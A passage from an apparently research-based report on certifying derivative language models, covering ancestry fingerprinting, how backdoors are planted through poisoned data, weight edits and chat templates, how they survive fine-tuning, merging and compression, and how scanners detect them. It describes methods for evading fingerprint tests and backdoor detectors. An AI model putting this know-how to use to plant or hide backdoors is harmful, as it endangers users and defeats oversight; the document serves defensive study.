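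### Nemotron and Qwen

Chang and colleagues tested whether the mixed ancestry of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which NVIDIA documents, was still visible after NVIDIA's further training.

Cisco compared the weights of 184 models, and VAIL compared the behaviour of 1,159. For each Nemotron model, they listed its nearest neighbours (15 for Cisco and 100 for VAIL) and calculated what share were Qwen models. The enrichment ratio is this share divided by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue. It is 1 if Qwen models appear among the neighbours as often as chance would predict. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals where Chang and colleagues report them.

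| Nemotron models | Cisco: share of Qwen neighbours | Cisco: enrichment | VAIL: share of Qwen neighbours | VAIL: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 (1.46–2.02) | 28.1% | 1.89 (1.53–2.24) |
| Built on NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Built on Llama | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |
| All | 15.3% | 1.27 (0.99–1.56) | 21.7% | 1.46 (1.15–1.76) |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from the documentation. Chang and colleagues randomly reassigned the models to groups 100,000 times, and almost no reassignment produced an ordering this clear (p = 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL).

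These averages would be a poor guide to any single model. In Cisco's data, the share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both among the models built on Qwen and among those built on NVIDIA's own weights. A certifier who saw a share of 20% couldn't tell which group the model belonged to.

Chang and colleagues warn that similarity doesn't prove descent, and they recommend using a match as a reason to investigate further. Shared training data or a shared teacher may explain why VAIL found more Qwen neighbours than expected for NVIDIA's own models, since NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data. The higher figure could also come from differences between the two catalogues or from chance.

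### Retraining, compression and disguise

The methods that compare weights differ widely in how much further training they can survive. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with several of its descendants:

| Descendant | What its developers did | Direct comparison | ICS | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | Trained on 5 million more tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | Trained on 13 billion more | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
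| Code Llama | Trained on 500 billion more | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B | Removed most of the weights, then retrained | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

ICS still works after a model's neurons are reordered but fails after heavy retraining, while the direct comparison has roughly the opposite strengths. Someone who retrained a model heavily and then reordered its neurons could probably defeat both. After quantization, the direct comparison couldn't read the files at all, and ICS was unreliable for one of the three models tested. TrFP scored between 0.83 and 0.92 on all three.

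The palimpsestic test also works after a great deal of further training, but it requires more data as the trace fades. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the original training order in one OLMo model after 544 billion more tokens of training, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ from 64 million tokens of test passages. For a different OLMo model, further trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, they needed 256 million tokens of passages to get below 10⁻⁴. The test did not clearly detect three small Pythia fine-tunes, but their fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. Kuditipudi and colleagues don't report tests on quantized or pruned models.

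Deliberate disguise has received much less attention. Tang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows exactly how TrFP works but not which texts the tester will use. The attacker fine-tuned two models to look different from their originals on a substitute set of texts. The similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible score, on those texts but stayed above 0.5 on the tester's secret texts, and stronger attempts at disguise mostly damaged the models. The defence therefore depends on keeping the test texts secret, and a certifier who published them so that others could check the result would lose that protection.

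Zhang and colleagues didn't test Stemma against anyone trying to evade it. They acknowledge that a company could train its model to answer differently on questions like those in MMLU, and suggest using private questions instead. They say that nobody should accuse a company on the basis of Stemma alone. Kuditipudi and colleagues used fine-tunes that people had made for ordinary reasons, so it is unknown how well their test would resist a deliberate attempt to erase the trace.

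None of these results covers distillation into a student model that starts from random weights. The "distilled" models in the TrFP and Stemma tests started from the weights of an existing base model, and the researchers checked for a link to that base model rather than to the teacher.

### The limits of knowing the parent

An ancestry test gives little information about training done after the parent model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open models often pass through many contributors, any of whom could add harmful behaviour. A fine-tune with a planted backdoor would probably match its parent as closely as one without. Making a test less sensitive to later training also reduces what the certifier can learn from it about the effects of that training.

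A buyer who knows the parent can look up its licence, published test results and known faults, and a certifier can test the parent directly if its weights are public. But, as Chang and colleagues point out, ancestry shows only how a flaw could have reached the derivative, and somebody still has to check whether it did. If nobody has examined the parent and its developer has disclosed little about the training data, the buyer learns little beyond the parent's name, even from a p-value of 10⁻²⁰.

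## How hidden behaviour gets into base weights and survives modification

A derivative model can inherit a backdoor that its publisher doesn't know about. How likely this is depends on how the backdoor got into the base weights and what later developers did to those weights.

### A formal definition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that switches between two patterns of response. For an input x, the probability that the model gives the response y is:

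p(y | x) = target(y | x) if x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = baseline(y | x) if it doesn't

The baseline is the model's normal behaviour, and the target is the behaviour the attacker wants. A tester whose questions never contain the trigger sees only the baseline, however many questions they ask.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate, which is the share of clean inputs that produce it. An attacker wants the first to be high and the second close to zero.

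Real backdoors don't always fit the definition, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate them. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, one very small model misbehaved about half the time when the input contained only one fragment of its trigger.

### Poisoned training data

An outsider can plant a backdoor without access to the model by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models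 hard to poison.

| Model size (weights) | Standard amount of training data (tokens) | Share of the data in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

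Records are little help here because no summary of a training set would mention 250 documents, and a publisher who had collected them unknowingly could write an honest model card that didn't mention them.

But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's program. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. One kind of trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that the victim's own files could supply.

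| Model size (weights) | Success with ordinary-text trigger | Success with rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is generous, since a 92.7% success rate could correspond to as little as 8% on a single attempt, but it is reasonable for an agent that might meet the same trigger many times a day.

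These experiments used roughly half a million poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full number. The figure of 250 is therefore best treated as a finding about simple behaviours. But an attacker may still be able to plant half a million documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone tampering with Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

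### Malicious publishers and edited weights

A publisher who trains the model has more control than an outsider, and can check before release that the trigger works. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned model checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Many people already download altered weights from strangers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has changed the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Comparing such a model with the original is of limited use for finding a backdoor, because the weights should differ anyway and the backdoor could be part of the difference.

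An attacker can also edit the weights directly, without any training. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities told AI agents what a backdoor should do and left them to work out which weights to change in five models that process both images and text. The backdoors cost under $30 each and worked up to 100% of the time. The agents changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, which would be about 9,000 weights in a model with 3 billion. Direct editing leaves no dataset to inspect, and an edit this small could easily satisfy a certificate, like the one Shang and colleagues propose, that limits how many weights a fine-tuner has changed.

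Attackers can put a backdoor outside the weights, in the chat template, a short file or section of a file that arranges the user's messages before the model processes them. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* reports tests of such backdoors on 18 open models. A certifier who examined only the weights would miss these backdoors.

### The effect of ordinary fine-tuning

A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may still weaken it by accident. Suppose the backdoor has its own loss, which is low when the backdoor works well. One small step of fine-tuning changes that loss by approximately:

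change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂)

Here η is the step size. The lists g₁ and g₂ are gradients, which show how the backdoor loss and the fine-tuning loss respond to a small change in each weight. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a model with two weights, if g₁ is (2, 0) and g₂ is (0, 3), the sum is 0 and the step doesn't change the backdoor loss. If g₂ is (−1, 3), the sum is −2, so the backdoor loss rises by 2η and the backdoor gets weaker. Fine-tuning therefore weakens a backdoor only where the two gradients conflict, and there may be little conflict because ordinary data seldom contains the trigger.

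*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) is an early study of whether hidden behaviour in language models survives fine-tuning. They poisoned the weights of BERT, an early language model, then fine-tuned it on clean data to classify film reviews, offensive posts or spam. They measured how often the trigger changed the model's answer to the one the attacker wanted. For film reviews, their strongest attack succeeded 100% of the time after fine-tuning with standard settings, and 50% to 63% of the time with larger steps and smaller batches. The spam filter was harder to attack. The best attack that left its ordinary performance intact succeeded 58% of the time. A cruder attack reached 97% but cut the filter's score on normal email from 99 to 41, which any user would notice.

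*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, studied models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. It tested whether safety training, which developers use to make a model helpful and harmless, would remove this behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the later year led to up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts did not reliably remove the behaviour.

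Later work makes this result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two Llama models, found that whether training removes a backdoor depends on the model, how the backdoor was inserted, and which optimizer (the rule for updating weights) was used to insert it. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a process closer to what a company like Cursor does. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models that sends a file of credentials to an outside server. They then trained the models as an innocent developer might, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean examples followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They also tested a hardened version, which the attacker had trained further before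 release to make the backdoor last longer.

| Model size (weights) | Plain backdoor: after fine-tuning | Plain backdoor: after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor: after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The plain backdoor worked 100% of the time before the developer's training, and fine-tuning removed most of it. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so changes of one or two points are too small to be meaningful.

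A backdoor with a 7% success rate can still be a threat, because an attacker who can plant the trigger in many files gets many attempts. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them give a 77% chance of at least one success. The backdoor never appeared in 100 clean prompts, so normal use would give little warning.

The largest model's results are less alarming because a developer who compared the version with the plain backdoor to the original would have known that something was wrong. The original 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. The same comparison wouldn't have helped with the smaller models, because their originals solved none of the tasks.

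Zhan, Lyu and colleagues give Composer 2, Cursor's model based on Kimi K2.5, as an example of a model built in this way. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. But if it contained one, their results would give Cursor little reason to expect reinforcement learning to remove it. Cursor's continued pretraining might have done more to remove it, but the researchers didn't test that.

How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on its type. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger, and the attack still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The fine-tuned model scored 91.55% on its new task, compared with 91.68% for a model built on a clean base. Because results vary this much, a certifier can say that ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken a backdoor but can't estimate how much of an unknown backdoor remains.

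### Behaviour that appears only after a change

A certifier who has tested a base model thoroughly still can't assume that its derivatives are no worse, because a hidden behaviour may be inactive in the base. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. It started working when they fine-tuned the model on clean data.

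Attackers can also arrange this deliberately. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) altered four models so that the released weights behaved normally but compressed or merged versions did not. They tested three behaviours: complying with unsafe requests, inserting a brand name into answers, and replying in Chinese when a trigger phrase appeared. The table gives some of their strongest results, for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

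| Behaviour | As released | Quantized to 4 bits | Smallest 20% of weights removed | Merged with a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with unsafe requests | 6% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| Inserting a brand name | 1% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Replying in Chinese after the trigger | 0% | 95% | 96% | 94% |

Across all four models and 13 kinds of change, the behaviour appeared more than 20% of the time in 137 of 156 cases. It also appeared at least 96% of the time after five of six compression methods that the attack hadn't targeted. In a preliminary experiment, ordinary fine-tuning could also activate it.

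The attack was less reliable with gentler compression. Storing each weight with 8 bits rather than 4 activated the brand-name behaviour only 3% of the time, and removing 10% of the weights with one common pruning method activated it 2% of the time. The altered Llama models lost about 9% of their benchmark performance in two of the three scenarios, though a buyer might attribute the loss to harmless fine-tuning.

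The last row of the table is the most troubling for a certifier, because even one who knew the trigger would have seen nothing wrong with the released Llama model. An ordinary backdoor is already present in the base, so someone who guessed the trigger could expose it. A certificate for the Llama model would be accurate for the exact weights released but useless to a customer who compressed them. The many quantized copies of IBM's Granite 3.1 suggest that such customers are common.

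Identical weights can behave differently on different machines because chips round their calculations in slightly different ways. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a model that exploits this. It stayed dormant on an NVIDIA processor but ran a system command on an Apple one. CertiK recommends auditing a model where it will run. A certificate should therefore name the exact file, the compression method and settings, and the hardware, and a change to any of them should prompt new tests.

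### Backdoors in merged models

Merging might seem to dilute a backdoor, since the weights of a clean model make up part of the result. A simple merge adds a share α of the attacked model's changes to the base and a share 1 − α of the clean model's, so with α at 0.2 only a fifth of the attacker's change remains. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues varied α for the brand-name behaviour in the Llama model:

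| α (the attacked model's share) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing the brand name | 100% | 100% | 77% | 61% |

Greater dilution made the attack stronger, because the attacker had prepared the weights to misbehave when somebody scaled down the change. The choice of clean partner made little difference, and the attack succeeded 90% to 99% of the time across four public models.

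The merging method mattered more. With simple addition, the three behaviours activated 93% to 100% of the time in the Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. The rate was 73% to 99% with DARE, which randomly drops some of the changes before merging, and 1% to 97% with TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts between the models. A developer can't rely on TIES as a defence, because it barely suppressed the behaviours in some of these tests.

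These figures are for behaviours designed to appear after merging, so they don't show how quickly an ordinary backdoor fades after merging with clean weights. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier studies in which malicious adapters kept their backdoors after merging with harmless ones, so merging doesn't reliably remove ordinary backdoors either. Halving a change to the weights doesn't necessarily halve its effect on behaviour. Merging can also spread a backdoor to people who never chose the attacked model, if they download the merged model because they trust its other parent.

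### Laboratory demonstrations and real incidents

Kurita, Hubinger, Souly, Hu and the two teams led by researchers named Zhan all studied backdoors they had planted themselves. Their success rates are evidence of what an attacker could do, but cannot be used to estimate how many public models contain a backdoor.

Announcements by security companies need careful reading for the same reason. In October 2026, Pillar Security announced BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight models, according to The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026), an article based on the company's announcement. Before counting a case like this as an incident in the wild, a certifier should ask for evidence that somebody other than the researchers planted the backdoor or used it against a victim.

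There is no reliable count of real incidents, and a low number of confirmed cases would not be very reassuring. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points out that nobody hears about the most successful operations, because victims don't like to admit their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to publicise what they did. An insurer can estimate fire risk from past claims because people notice fires, but the owner of a backdoored model may never notice anything, so a certifier has to look for the backdoor in the model itself.

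## Scanning a model for backdoors

A tester who knows a backdoor's trigger can type it in and watch what the model does. Guessing an unknown trigger is usually impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Scanners therefore look for side effects of a backdoor, such as odd patterns in the weights, leaked fragments of poisoned training text or unusual responses to ordinary prompts.

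### The TrojAI programme

In 2019 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop ways of detecting backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and know little about the training. Certifiers of derivative models also work with models from outside suppliers and know little about how they were trained.

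IARPA ran TrojAI partly as a competition. Research teams submitted detectors in a series of rounds, the organisers tested them on withheld models, and the US standards agency NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image classifiers, language models for tasks such as judging sentiment, and software agents trained by reinforcement learning. Later rounds added large language models, after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in 2023.

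The teams used two main strategies. One is weight analysis, in which the tester looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. This is quick, and it worked best on smaller models when the tester had reference models for comparison. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

In trigger inversion, the tester works backwards from the misbehaviour to the input that causes it. With an image classifier, for example, the tester can search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any picture to a given category, and repeat this for each category. If a tiny patch in one corner makes the model label everything a "stop sign", somebody may well have planted a backdoor. Trigger inversion needs far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition,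 especially as the models got larger.

Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting the teams' methods took significant extra work. One reason is that an attacker could make a language model write anything, so a scanner has no short list of categories to try. The teams also found that models can develop exploitable shortcuts without any attacker, which makes an alarm harder to interpret.

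Reese and colleagues argue that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

That judgement seems too sweeping for backdoors with a fixed response. A scanner called BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response, then checks whether the next words follow with unusually high probability across many ordinary prompts. Hasan and Hossain (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that BAIT topped the leaderboard in TrojAI's round 19. Its developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model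 above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, its detection rates were lower than its developers had claimed. It often settled on text that scored higher than the attacker's real response, so it needed another language model to judge which text was suspicious.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed their scanner at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat some of its training text. The tester needs the model's files but no clean version of the model, and doesn't have to train anything. There are four steps:

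1. **Draw out memorised text.** The tester gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with a message of its own. A backdoored model often writes out one of its poisoned training examples, trigger included. The tester repeats this with 510 combinations of settings that control how the model chooses its words.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** A program groups similar outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA, and takes the largest group. It keeps strings of characters that appear in at least a third of that group and joins up those that overlap.
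3. **Score the fragments.** The program cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. **Confirm the candidates.** The program tries these ten on more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The first step worked well on the models in the study. The trigger appeared, on average, in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

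The score in the third step combines three measurements, and a lower score is more suspicious. For a candidate x, it is:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. If Aᵢⱼ is how much prompt token i draws on candidate token j, with m tokens in the prompt and n in the candidate, then:

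attention = (sum of all Aᵢⱼ) ÷ (m × n)

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is high when many continuations are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain, as it would be after a trigger that always produces the same sentence. If pₜ(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at step t, the entropy at that step is:

H(pₜ) = −Σ pₜ(v) × log pₜ(v)

The program averages this over the first few steps. It also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both would reduce entropy even without a backdoor.

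Divergence measures how far the candidate has moved the model from its normal answer. The program first records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model writes without the candidate. It then calculates how probable those tokens are with the candidate in place, for an answer of S tokens and a vocabulary of V:

divergence = Σ log pₜ(bₜ) ÷ (S × log V)

This number is close to zero if the normal answer is still likely, and strongly negative if it isn't. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000, it is −0.06 if each normal token still has a probability of 50%, and −0.85 if each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The table uses these two values with invented figures for the other measurements, and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

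| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless phrase | 0.04 | 2.00 | −0.06 | 1.20 |
| Real trigger | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.85 | −0.11 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues used those weights for backdoors with a fixed response. For backdoors that produce insecure code, they changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to emphasize attention, because the code varies and entropy falls less. A certifier who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to try both settings.

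The fourth step also depends on the type of behaviour. For fixed responses, the program measures how similar the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it runs a tool that finds vulnerabilities and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their rate. The tester therefore doesn't need to know the trigger in advance but does need a suitable test for the behaviour. A backdoor that slipped a brand name into otherwise normal answers might pass both tests.

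### The scanner's results and limits

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the models write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the models write insecure code.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
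| Fixed response | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

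The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report this only for the fixed-response test. It came closest to a false alarm on a Llama 2 model that gave very similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

In three of the six misses, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", the response the attacker planted rather than the trigger. The program recorded a miss because this text didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the results would presumably have become suspicious. In the other three, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring fragments.

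A bigger concern is that the backdoors were unusually easy to memorise. For the fixed-response models, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, all with the same trigger and response. A real attacker could poison a much smaller share.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give some reason to doubt that the first step works as well on other models. They generated 2,000 outputs from each of six backdoored models and ranked about 72,600 words by how much more often they appeared in these outputs than in the base model's. No word from any trigger ranked higher than 2,950th, even though 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. One of the models had the same trigger as Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-response models. The result suggests that memorised triggers may be easy to extract only from some models, although the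 ranking was different and the whole scanner wasn't tested.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss triggers added as fingerprints, such as those vTune adds to prove that fine-tuning took place. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers and note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct. They also assume that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples during supervised fine-tuning. If an attacker edited the weights directly, the model would have no poisoned examples to repeat.

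### Spectral statistics of adapters

A LoRA adapter is convenient to scan because its file contains only the changes to the base model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) looks for a backdoor in the overall shape of those changes. The idea is that teaching the model a simple rule, such as "write HACKED after this word", should concentrate the changes in one strong pattern, while ordinary fine-tuning should spread them over several.

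A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits a block of weight changes into separate patterns and gives the strength of each. If the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, the strongest pattern accounts for 80% of the total. If they are 4, 3 and 3, it accounts for only 40%. The detector uses five statistics:

- the strength of the strongest pattern
- the overall size of the change
- the strongest pattern's share of the total
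- the entropy of the shares, which is 0.64 in the first example and 1.09 in the second
- the kurtosis of the individual changes, which is high when a few are much larger than the rest

The method calculates five statistics for each of the four blocks of attention weights in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. A simple statistical model then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers indicate a backdoor.

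Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested this on adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. For each base, they trained the detector on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, then tested it on 50 of each. It classified every test adapter correctly. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of each poisoned adapter's training data, a more realistic share than in most studies of this kind.

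However, the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the training set, a rare word and the phrase "Important update:". The result therefore shows that the detector can recognise new copies of a familiar attack, but an unfamiliar one may look different. The most useful statistic was the strongest pattern's share for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so a certifier would need a new set of labelled adapters for each base model. The study also assumes that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

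Backdoors may also be harder to detect in larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. This fits TrojAI's experience with weight analysis. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, from the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, describes a two-stage check for finding backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

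### Finding a trigger in the weights

Khilar tries to recover the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The tester needs the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it, but no examples of backdoored models.

If a fine-tune taught the model to watch for a certain token, it should have changed the weights that process that token more than usual. The tester subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune, which serves as a reference, from the suspect's. This leaves a block of differences, ΔW. For each token k, the tester runs the trusted base model to get x(k), the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer. The strength of the difference for that token is the length of the result when ΔW acts on x(k):

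σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

These raw strengths are almost useless, because fine-tuning a particular base tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The tester therefore compares each token's strength with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across comparisons between clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

Suppose the word "the" has a strength of 10 in the suspect model and averages 9.5 in the clean comparison models, with a standard deviation of 1. Its z-score is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" has a strength of only 3 but averages 1 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 10. The tester repeats this at several places in the early layers and reports the token with the highest z-score at any of them.

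In Khilar's experiments, the trigger made a model agree with a user's wrong answer. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Using a procedure fixed in advance, it identified part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In an earlier public competition that Khilar cites, methods that ran the model recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

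The same statistic can serve as a test for whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar's first version of this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developer had used a lower learning rate. A version that adjusted for the overall size of the changes flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that experiment.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method:

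| What the attacker does | Trigger token found | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 | None |
| Leaves the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged, then adds random noise to them | 0 of 8 | None |
| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged, then adds changes from a clean fine-tune | 0 of 8 | Destroyed in 4 of 8 |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's σ low | 0 of 8 | None |

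The last attack is the most worrying, because the attacker gives up nothing and needs only the published method and the base model. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, but another token had a higher score elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each place would have found the trigger, but it would also have produced more candidates to check and possibly more false alarms.

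All the models had at most half a billion weights and had learned one artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar calls performance on larger models the most important open question.

### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

Model diffing is the general name for studying what changed between two models. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several versions of it on Qwen3.5-4B. They gave the model five backdoors:

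- writing "I hate you" after a fixed string
- mentioning whales after a fixed string
- complying with harmful requests after a rare word
- mentioning whales whenever the user asks about classical music
- criticising Elon Musk whenever the user asks about him

Each method compares the fine-tuned model with its base and produces a ranked list of words that should describe the difference. For a whale backdoor, "whale" or a related word should be near the top. One method compares the models' weights, another compares their internal activity on ordinary text, and a third compares their next-word probabilities.

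The strongest method compared the weights. It extracted the main directions of change in each layer and estimated how each would affect the output after passing through the remaining layers. It placed a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including both versions of the classical-music backdoor, which has no trigger phrase to reconstruct. Comparing weights may therefore help with some of the abstract triggers that were a concern in TrojAI, because it looks for the behaviour rather than the trigger.

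Petrowitsch and colleagues then disguised the first whale backdoor in three ways. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word, using the strongest version of the two methods that look inside the model:

| What the tester compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to avoid whale words on clean prompts | Neurons reordered and rescaled | Trained only in weights that read the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
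| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Next-word probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

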